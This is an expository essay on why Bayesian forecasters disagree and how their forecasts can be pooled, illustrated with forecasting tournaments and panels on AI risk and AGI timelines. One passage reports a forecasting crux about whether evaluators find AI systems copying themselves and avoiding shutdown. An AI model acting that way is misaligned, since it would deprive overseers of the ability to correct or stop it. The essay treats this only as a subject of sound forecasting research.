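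Real conversations are also harder because people can seldom tell from a probability how much evidence it is based on. Aumann considers a coin of unknown bias, where both people initially think every bias is equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will too, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If Ruth says 2/3 and Tom says 1/3, and each knows that the other saw a single toss, they both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, the one who saw more has reason to give extra weight to their own probability, and they may need several more rounds of exchanging probabilities to agree.

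Even when the two agree, they may not have used all their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with two fair dice. Alice and Bob each roll one in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Whatever they rolled, each gives a probability of 1/6. Their agreement is common knowledge, and announcing their probabilities again will not change them. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the numbers matched.

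Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any small change to the probabilities removes such cases. Suppose the dice are slightly uneven, so that each face has a different chance, from 16.4% for a one to 17.0% for a six. If Alice rolls a six, her probability of a match is 17.0%, and anyone who hears that number can tell what she rolled. But this requires people to state their probabilities exactly. If Alice rounded to the nearest five percentage points, she would say 15% whatever she rolled.

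In the reviewer's other example, two people agree before they share anything. A coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely. Each person sees one of the first two tosses, chosen at random, and doesn't know which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both give a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. When they hear each other's probabilities, they move up to 94%, since they may have seen different tosses. If they also said which tosses they had seen, they would end at 90% if they had seen the same toss and 99% if they had seen different ones.

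### Forecasters with different priors

All of this depends on the shared prior. Suppose instead that Tom starts at 1% and Ruth at 99%, and that they see the same three pieces of evidence. Tom thinks each piece is ten times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and that the pieces are independent given whether it will happen. By Bayes' rule, each piece multiplies his odds by ten, so they rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99. The table shows Ruth's forecasts if she reads the evidence as Tom does or the opposite way.

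| Pieces seen | Tom | Ruth, same reading | Ruth, opposite reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| One | 9.2% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Two | 50.3% | 99.99% | 49.7% |
| Three | 91.0% | 99.999% | 9.0% |

If they read the evidence in the same way, the gap between their probabilities falls from 98 points to 9, but Ruth's odds are still 9,801 times Tom's. Tom gives a 9% chance that the event won't happen, and Ruth gives about one in 100,000, so the two would pay very different prices for insurance against that outcome.

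In the last column, Ruth and Tom swap sides. Suppose the event is a drug's approval and the evidence is three requests from regulators for more data. Tom thinks regulators rarely bother to ask about a drug they mean to reject, while Ruth thinks they rarely need to ask about one they mean to approve. Both remain coherent throughout, because the probability axioms don't fix how likely a request is in either case. After the second request they are only half a point apart, so anyone who checked then would conclude that the evidence had settled their disagreement.

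Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give the exact condition under which shared evidence drives two forecasters apart. The forecaster with the lower probability must think the evidence is more likely if the event won't happen, and the one with the higher probability must think it is more likely if the event will happen. In their example, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. They then learn who won each party's primary, and their forecasts move to 33% and 67%. Both responses are reasonable, because the first expert considers the party's nominee the weakest candidate in the field and the second considers the same nominee the strongest.

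Shared evidence can even create disagreement between two people who started with the same forecast. Suppose Ruth gives some claim a 90% probability and Tom gives it 10%, and someone tosses a coin that both consider fair and unrelated to the claim. They forecast the event that either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, both give this event 50%. If the coin lands heads, Ruth moves to 90% and Tom to 10%. Two people who give an event the same probability may therefore not share a prior, because a shared prior also requires them to agree on how the event and the evidence are related.

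Nielsen and Stewart mention a 1979 experiment in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and ended up disagreeing more. Psychologists took this as a clear failure of reasoning. Mathematically, individually coherent people could have responded the same way, but this doesn't prove that the participants were coherent.

### What unlimited evidence can do

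In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result on when a longer supply of evidence brings forecasters together. Two forecasters with different priors watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, both are certain that the gap between their forecasts of the rest of the stream will shrink to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* also gives a one-sided version. If Ruth rules out nothing that Tom thinks possible, Tom is certain that their forecasts will merge, but Ruth need not be.

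The condition on zero-probability events is stricter than it looks, because it also covers events that depend on the whole infinite sequence of observations. Suppose Tom is certain that a coin is fair, and Ruth is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both consider every finite sequence of tosses possible, but Tom gives probability zero to a long-run share of 60% heads, and Ruth gives zero to 50%. However many tosses they see, Tom will keep forecasting a 50% chance of heads and Ruth 60%. Nielsen and Stewart point out that one forecaster's 0% against another's 0.0001% violates the condition, while 1% against 99% doesn't. They also deny that rationality requires the condition, which seems right, since the probability axioms don't require forecasters to consider the same events possible.

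Each forecaster's certainty about this conclusion comes from their own prior, and the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement may take. The theorem also concerns forecasts of the data, and agreement on those may not settle the question people care about. Tom and Ruth in the swap example can agree on every forecast of the data and still disagree about the event. Suppose Tom thinks that 10 in 11 signals will be positive if the event is going to happen and 1 in 11 if it isn't, while Ruth thinks the reverse. If Tom initially gives the event a 1% chance and Ruth gives it 99%, they assign the same probability to every possible sequence of signals. After a long run of mostly positive signals, they will still agree about the next signal, but Tom will be almost sure that the event will happen and Ruth almost sure that it won't.

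If two forecasters' predictions of the data keep differing by enough, betting against them can make unlimited money from at least one of them. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2018) considers two bettors, each betting against a different forecaster at prices that forecaster considers fair. The bettors can bet so that at least one of them grows rich without limit. Suppose Ruth says 90% and Tom says 10% about one event after another. Under Vovk's formula, a bettor's money is multiplied by 5 when the forecaster they bet against gave 10% to what happened, and by 5/9 when that forecaster gave it 90%. On every event, one bettor's money is multiplied by 5 and the other's by 5/9, so the product of their fortunes grows by a factor of 25/9. If both begin with $1, at least one has $165 or more after ten events.

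The bettors set their stakes after hearing both forecasts, so this test is fair only to people who would keep their forecasts after hearing each other's. Ruth and Tom would change theirs because they share a prior.

### Uncertainty about what the evidence means

Readings as opposed as those in the swap example may be unusual, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that much smaller differences can be enough for disagreement to last. In the standard model, both forecasters know how often the signals point the right way, and with enough signals both learn the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues studied forecasters who are very slightly unsure of that frequency.

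To put numbers on their example, suppose Ruth and Tom want to know whether a treatment works, and both see the results of an endless series of studies. Tom starts with a probability of 1/3 that it works, and Ruth with 2/3. Tom is 99.9% sure that between 79.75% and 80.25% of the studies will give the right answer. Ruth is just as sure that the share will be between 80.75% and 81.25%. Each leaves a 0.1% chance that the studies carry no information about the treatment, in which case any share of positive results is equally likely.

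| Long-run share of positive studies | Tom | Ruth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 33% | Almost 100% | 67 points |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| 20% | Almost 0% | 67% | 67 points |
| 19% | 33% | Almost 0% | 33 points |
| Anything else | 33% | 67% | 33 points |

If 80% of the studies are positive, Tom sees what he expected from a treatment that works and becomes almost certain that it does. Ruth expected 81% or 19%. After enough studies, chance can't explain the difference, so she concludes that the studies are uninformative and returns to her prior. Whatever the share, at least one of them fails to learn, and their final probabilities differ by at least 33 points. Even before seeing the studies, each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

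This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because Ruth and Tom do come to agree about how many future studies will be positive. They still disagree about whether the treatment works.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example that supports the general idea behind Ruth's rejection of the studies, though rejecting them over a single percentage point may seem perverse. If a country were suspected of running a secret nuclear weapons programme, radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would make us doubt the instruments. How much disagreement survives depends on how quickly a forecaster's probabilities fall with distance from the expected share. A tiny amount of uncertainty can leave a large permanent gap if they fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if they fall quickly, as in a normal distribution. The result therefore removes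 the guarantee of agreement without making lasting disagreement inevitable. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when the uncertainty is small, the two forecasters' beliefs stay close together for long periods before they separate, so a period of agreement doesn't prove that the agreement will last.

### Should rational people share a prior?

The case for shared priors goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who, according to Aumann, argued in 1968 that differences in probability should come only from differences in information, because people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different beliefs. Hanson (2006) offers another argument, based on the origins of priors. Suppose Ruth learns that her optimism about drugs is an accident of upbringing and that she could as easily have been raised a pessimist. If she accepts that her upbringing had nothing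 to do with which drugs work, she seems to have little reason to trust her own prior over Tom's. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

Subjectivists, in the tradition of de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage, require only that each person be coherent. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists ever wanted more. Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each person, yet economists accept that one person may like opera and another may not without treating probabilities as personal too.

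Morris also used Aumann's theorem to argue against the common prior assumption. If people shared a prior, they could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people often do, including forecasters of AI, as the next section describes. Aumann had recognized this problem in 1976 but thought the evidence inconclusive, since people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Lederman replies that the argument needs all four of the extra assumptions. Scientists who have argued for decades may well share a prior without this being common knowledge.

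A more modest defence is that people who live in the same world will develop similar priors through experience. Acemoglu and colleagues set out partly to test this defence, and their result weakens it.

Models with different priors are also useful. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, explains bubbles in the price of newly issued shares by supposing that traders begin with different beliefs about the dividends. Each will pay extra for the chance to resell to someone more optimistic before everyone has learned the truth. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that some outcomes are impossible even without a shared prior.

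Harsanyi's view is very hard to refute. No two people have ever received exactly the same information, so a defender can always attribute a difference to some forgotten experience. But the dispute matters when deciding how to respond to a disagreement. Ruth should move towards Tom's 10% if it reflects something he has learned, even if he can't say what it was, but his number gives her no new evidence if it reflects only a different starting point. Aumann similarly argued that methods for bringing experts to agreement make sense if the experts are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

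### Could one prior explain a whole group's beliefs?

Whether people ought to share a prior is a separate question from whether a particular group could. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second question for people who have each ruled out some possibilities and spread their probability over the rest. Two people are compatible if they would agree after pooling their evidence, that is, if they give the same relative odds to the possibilities both still consider open. As with Ruth, Tom and Uma, a group can fail to be jointly coherent even when every pair in it is compatible.

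Suppose three people are trying to identify a metal. The first knows that it is grey, the second that it tarnishes, and the third that it is precious.

| | Platinum | Iron | Bismuth | Aluminium | Copper | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 30% | – | 50% | – | – |
| Second person | – | 20% | 30% | – | 50% | – |
| Third person | 30% | – | 20% | – | – | 50% |

Any two of the three forecasters have exactly one metal in common, so they would agree on it if they pooled their evidence. But no single prior fits all three forecasters, because it would have to make iron more likely than platinum, bismuth more likely than iron, and platinum more likely than bismuth, which is impossible.

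Biesel and colleagues worked out when this can happen. They use a drawing in which each person is a dot, a line joins two people who share a live possibility, and a triangle is filled in if all three people share one. Here the drawing is an empty triangle. They proved that checking every pair is enough, whatever the numbers, exactly when the drawing has no hole of this kind. In algebraic topology, this condition is the vanishing of the drawing's first cohomology.

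If there is at least one possibility that everyone in the group still takes seriously, the whole group can have a shared prior as long as every pair is compatible. Such a possibility exists whenever all the evidence is true and nobody has ruled out the right answer. In the example, no metal on the list is grey, precious and prone to tarnishing, so either somebody's evidence is wrong or the metal is one that all three have left out, such as silver.

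## What explains disagreement among people who forecast AI?

Ruth and Tom ended their disagreement by swapping evidence. If people who forecast AI disagree for the same reason, because each knows things that the others don't, a long argument should bring their forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has arranged two such arguments about whether AI will destroy humanity, and the forecasts barely changed in either.

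### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Others were specialists in the threats under discussion, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well on them.

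Superforecasters and AI experts were much further apart on the long term. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The table adds the median forecasts for two earlier dates. All the forecasts are from 2022.

| Extinction caused by AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds |
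|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In percentage points, the gap grows with time but is still under three points in 2100, while in odds it is largest for 2030. The gap is much smaller than Ruth and Tom's 80 points, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would care a good deal about a factor of eight. The medians also don't show the disagreement within the groups. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk by 2100 below one in a million.

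Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about a distant future. They argue that it is less puzzling if people with limited powers of reasoning were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated the long-term forecasts other people would give.

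The lack of movement does count against the explanation that worked for Ruth and Tom. People who share a prior, and know that they do, should not still be a factor of eight apart after months of telling each other their numbers and reasons. (The original gap is weaker evidence. Someone who comes across alarming evidence about AI is more likely to become a specialist in it, so specialists could start out more worried even under a shared prior.)

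But Bayesians who have different priors or interpret the evidence differently can stay far apart. Even if both sides had interpreted every argument the same way, the factor of eight would have remained. If both already knew the main arguments before June 2022, their forecasts need not have changed either.

The extreme long-term forecasts don't distinguish between the explanations either. Suppose someone thinks that AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities, and that this is decades away. Even without any bias, their forecasts for the next few years will be unremarkable and their forecast for 2100 will be alarming.

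Overestimating other people's forecasts is better evidence, though it too can happen without a mistake. When Ruth says 90%, she should expect Tom's forecast to average about 76%, because of the 100 drugs she rates at 90%, he agrees on 82 and says 10% on the other 18. On those 18, her estimate of his forecast is far too high, even though she has made no mistake. Forecasters with unusual private information will overestimate or underestimate others' forecasts in the same way. This explanation is less convincing once they have spent months hearing what the others think.

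### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The second argument was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people in 2023 because those people disagreed strongly about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. The size of the initial gap between the groups therefore reflects how they were recruited and is very little evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

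Over eight weeks in April and May, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", meaning short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. The table gives the median answers.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
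| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

If the groups had differed only in their priors and had read every argument the same way, the arguments should have multiplied both groups' odds by the same number. Instead, the concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. That is roughly what would happen if each side had learned a little from the other. This evidence is thin because medians of 11 people are easy to shift and many participants didn't credit the arguments with changing their minds. The concerned group's final odds were still about 208 times the sceptics'.

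One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both sides expected either answer to move them in the same direction. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years of progress without one would make the concerned group less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

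A little algebra shows why the number is so low. Suppose that the two sides agreed on what the answer would mean, with a probability a of catastrophe if it is yes and b if it is no. They would then disagree about catastrophe only because they disagree about METR's findings. If the concerned participant gives "yes" a probability of q and the sceptic gives it r, the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe is

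(q − r) × (a − b).

A forecast of 20% is an average of a and b, so the larger must be at least 20%. For the crux to explain the whole gap, the sceptic would have to accept at least a 20% chance of catastrophe if METR's answer was yes. The 5% result implies that the disagreement is mostly about what a yes would mean, or about matters that no answer in 2030 will settle.

An individually coherent forecaster also cannot expect a crux to move her own probability up or down, because the possible revisions cancel out on average. Each side can only expect the other to move towards it.

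The two groups' best cruxes also differed. The concerned group's were about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though much debated, were not strong cruxes for either group. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds, which could reflect sensible deference or conformity.

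### Different starting points

The sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability to very capable AI by 2100, so their disagreement was about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues list four differences in expectations: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill every living human, and how well society will respond to the danger.

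Over 1,000 years the groups were only ten points apart, at 30% and 40%. But Rosenberg and colleagues had broadened the event from extinction to include large falls in population and very low well-being, and had set the deadline nine centuries later. Both changes give the sceptics more reason to assign a higher probability, so the similar forecasts don't show that the groups agree about extinction.

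These expectations came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after humans reached new continents. In the terms of the previous section, these look like different priors. The groups also gave different weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics generally doubted were useful for forecasting. This is closer to a difference in likelihoods, since it concerns how often a convincing argument of this kind turns out to be right.

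Some readers of the study disputed the second point. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to supply a long argument, while those who expect continuity can point to history, so the concerned group may not be especially fond of theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. This reply works only if the superforecasters' doubts reflect information that the concerned group lacks. If the doubts come from a different prior, they give the concerned group no reason to change its forecasts.

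The 2023 study bears on Karger and colleagues' explanation of the tournament. Participants put in 25 to 100 hours each, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement didn't arise simply because each side ignored the other. A reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's own first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. People can also summarise an argument accurately and still dismiss it too quickly. Different priors and likelihoods seem enough to explain the gap, and confirmation-seeking may well have added to it.

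A sharper test will be possible in 2030, when most of the short-term questions resolve. The participants have already said how much each answer should change their minds. If they then find reasons not to do so, Karger and colleagues will have much better evidence than they have now.

### What the expert panel expects

The institute has since begun a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Each month, it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public on a new set of questions. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and AI policy specialists.

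The most recent forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive come from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

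The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The tenth wave, in June and July, was about the benefits that would follow from slower or faster progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Panelists were not asked for new AGI dates in that wave.

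People who quote "2050" often leave out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of that, or 40%. Their probability would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person.

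The typical expert also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives this century. That 26-year gap measures one person's uncertainty, and it would be the same if every expert had submitted this same forecast. Conversely, experts who are each nearly certain of the year could still disagree about which year it is.

Forecasters can disagree widely even when the groups they belong to give similar forecasts. In 2025, experts were asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter said 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10%. There was little sign that profession explained this gap, since economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups.

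Forecasters who give the same number can still disagree about the reasons for it. In late 2025, panellists forecast the value of AI companies and the growth of data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some explained high valuations and rapid building as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues enormously without more staff. Two people could give identical forecasts for these different reasons, then revise them in opposite directions when companies next published their accounts.

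### Forecasts of different events

People who disagree publicly about AGI are often forecasting different things, so we should check that two forecasts are about the same thing before trying to explain why they differ.

In October 2026, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital published the *State of AI Report 2026*. The last of its predictions for the next 12 months was "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares that prediction with two other forecasts.

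| Forecast | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that can replace people in an AI company's coding work | 2028 |
| Median expert on the panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI, as the panel defines it, exists | 2050 |

One person could coherently accept all three dates. AI might take over coding in 2028, and decades might still pass before it could do nearly every office job at a reasonable price and most panellists had acknowledged that it could. Benaich's report grades its predictions each year, and it rated the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee points out that without a definition, it is unclear how anyone will grade this one.

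Differences between the events don't explain the whole gap. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the people behind *AI 2027*, including Kokotajlo, had moved their expected date for AGI itself to between 2029 and 2032 by early 2026. They may use a less demanding definition of AGI than the panel does, but that is unlikely to account for a difference of about 20 years.

Small changes in a definition can change a forecast considerably. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation,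 they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job, so no individually coherent forecaster could expect the second event 56 years after the first. The researchers may have thought an occupation includes things that no list of tasks captures, such as a patient's trust in a doctor. AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large. Two newspapers could quote different answers from the same survey and appear to report a disagreement of half a century.

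The format of the answer can matter as much as the definition. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was below one in ten million.

Estimates of catastrophe are just as easy to mix up, but the three here don't contradict one another, since they cover different outcomes, time frames or groups of people. The AI Impacts survey found a median of 10% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, with no deadline. The tournament's 3% was for extinction by 2100. The 20% in the adversarial collaboration was for existential catastrophe, among people chosen because they were worried.

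Some forecasts also depend on a condition, such as how fast AI progresses. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel forecast whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of all people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people could accept both figures, and assume for simplicity that progress will be either slow or rapid, but disagree about which is more likely. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%, their overall forecasts of catastrophe will be 2.8% and 9.2%. Further argument about how dangerous each kind of progress would be won't resolve this difference, because they already agree on that and disagree only about how likely rapid progress is.

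### Forecasting the panel's opinion

A forecast of one event can easily be mistaken for a forecast of another, as one of the panel's own results shows. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually forecast the percentage of panellists who would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of what had happened.

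In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal separates three questions that the survey's report had conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to say that progress was rapid, and what share of the panel will say so. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or about 36%.

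The third question asks for a share of panellists rather than a probability, and the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same expert expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Under a squared-error score, which titotal says the panel uses, her best answer is 34%, the average of the two shares weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Under absolute error, it is 20%, the share she considers more likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

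The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the question, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", since people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened, but that the institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger added that the wording helps to separate a stubborn expert's own view from what their peers think, and that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

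Both defences are reasonable, but it's still unclear what the 23% means. As titotal notes, someone who expects a well-informed panel to be unanimous and someone who expects the panellists to answer at random could give the same number while holding very different beliefs about AI. It would be better to ask, as titotal recommends, for each expert's own probability as well as a forecast that the institute can score. The AGI question has a milder form of the same problem. It asks for a probability, but of a majority opinion, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 and then a decade of disagreement over whether it has arrived should answer 2050.

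None of this explains why Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event, a runaway improvement of AI software. In November 2026, Erdil put its probability at 10–20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. That gap is wider than the 20 points that separated the two groups in 2023, but it may be far smaller when measured as a ratio of odds. To move from 10% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that he considered nine times as likely if the runaway is coming as if it is not. The median sceptic of 2023 would have needed a ratio of 208 to reach the concerned group's 20%.

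## How do pooling rules work, and which properties conflict?

When forecasters continue to disagree, people who have to act on their forecasts need a way to combine them. A minister may want one number from a panel of experts, and a board may have to decide on behalf of members who disagree. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) survey the rules that philosophers and statisticians have proposed and conclude that no single rule suits every purpose. Part of the reason is mathematical, because several properties that each look essential can't all hold at once.

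### Three rules

The linear pool is a weighted average. If the forecasters give an event probabilities p1, p2, …, pn, and their weights w1, w2, …, wn are non-negative and add up to 1, the pooled probability is

w1p1 + w2p2 + … + wnpn.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean. If the forecasters' odds are o1, o2, …, on, the pooled odds are

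o1^w1 × o2^w2 × … × on^wn,

and odds of o are a probability of o/(1 + o). The median is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two if the number of forecasters is even.

Suppose Tom gives a new drug a 2% chance of approval, Ruth gives it 60%, and each forecast has a weight of one half. The linear pool gives 31%. The logarithmic pool multiplies Tom's odds of 2/98, or 0.0204, by Ruth's odds of 60/40, or 1.5, to get 0.0306. Taking the square root gives odds of 0.175, or a probability of 14.9%. The median is also 31%, because with two forecasters it equals the average.

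The logarithmic pool is so much lower because, in odds, 2% is much further from 50% than 60% is. Going from 50% to 2% divides the odds by 49, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5.

The linear pool is clearly right in one simple case, when the forecasts are success rates from independent samples of the same process. Suppose Tom's 2% comes from a sample of 50 similar drugs, of which one won approval, and Ruth's 60% comes from a separate sample of 50, of which 30 did. Together they have seen 31 approvals in 100, and 31% is the average of their forecasts. (Rates this different should make them wonder whether the drugs are similar.) Hess and Levine (2024) prove in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* that the best-fitting estimate in such cases is the linear pool weighted by sample size. If Ruth had seen only three approvals in five, the combined rate would be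 4 in 55, or 7.3%.

The rules differ most when someone gives a probability at or near zero. In this table, Ruth says 60%, Uma says 70%, and only Tom's forecast changes.

| Tom | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 60% |
| 2% | 44.0% | 29.3% | 60% |
| 0.0001% | 43.3% | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0% | 43.3% | 0% | 60% |

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' probabilities, so if one forecaster gives an outcome 0%, the pooled probability is also 0%. If another forecaster gives that outcome 100%, however, the pooled probability is undefined. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore restrict the rule to forecasters who give every outcome a nonzero probability.

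The veto is correct if Tom is calibrated, since events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 0% never happen, but it is a serious mistake if he has rounded 0.4% down to 0%. The linear pool has the opposite weakness. Its result barely changes whether Tom puts the chance at one in fifty or one in a million, and the median does not change at all. That difference matters a good deal when the event is a rare catastrophe.

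### What people want from a rule

The table shows which properties each pooling rule has when there are three or more possible outcomes and at least two forecasters have nonzero weight. "No" means the property fails for some forecasts, though it may hold for others.

| Property | Requirement | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual coherence | The pooled probabilities obey the axioms, as one person's should | Yes | Yes | No |
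| Event by event | The pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasts of that event | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unanimity | If everyone gives the same probabilities to all events, so does the pool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updating | Pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling | No | Yes | No |
| Independence | If everyone thinks two events are unrelated, they are unrelated in the pool | No | No | No |

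Elkin and Pettigrew also consider a stronger form of unanimity, which requires that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the pool does as well, even if they disagree about other events. The linear pool has this property too, but the logarithmic pool doesn't.

### Pooling and new evidence

The linear pool fails the updating requirement. Suppose Tom gives the drug a 2% chance of winning approval, Ruth gives it 60%, and both read a new laboratory result. Each considers the result ten times as likely if the drug will win approval as if it won't.

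| | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 2% | 16.9% |
| Ruth | 60% | 93.8% |
| Linear pool, if they update and then pool | 31% | 55.3% |
| Linear pool, if they pool and then update | 31% | 81.8% |
| Logarithmic pool, in either order | 14.9% | 63.6% |

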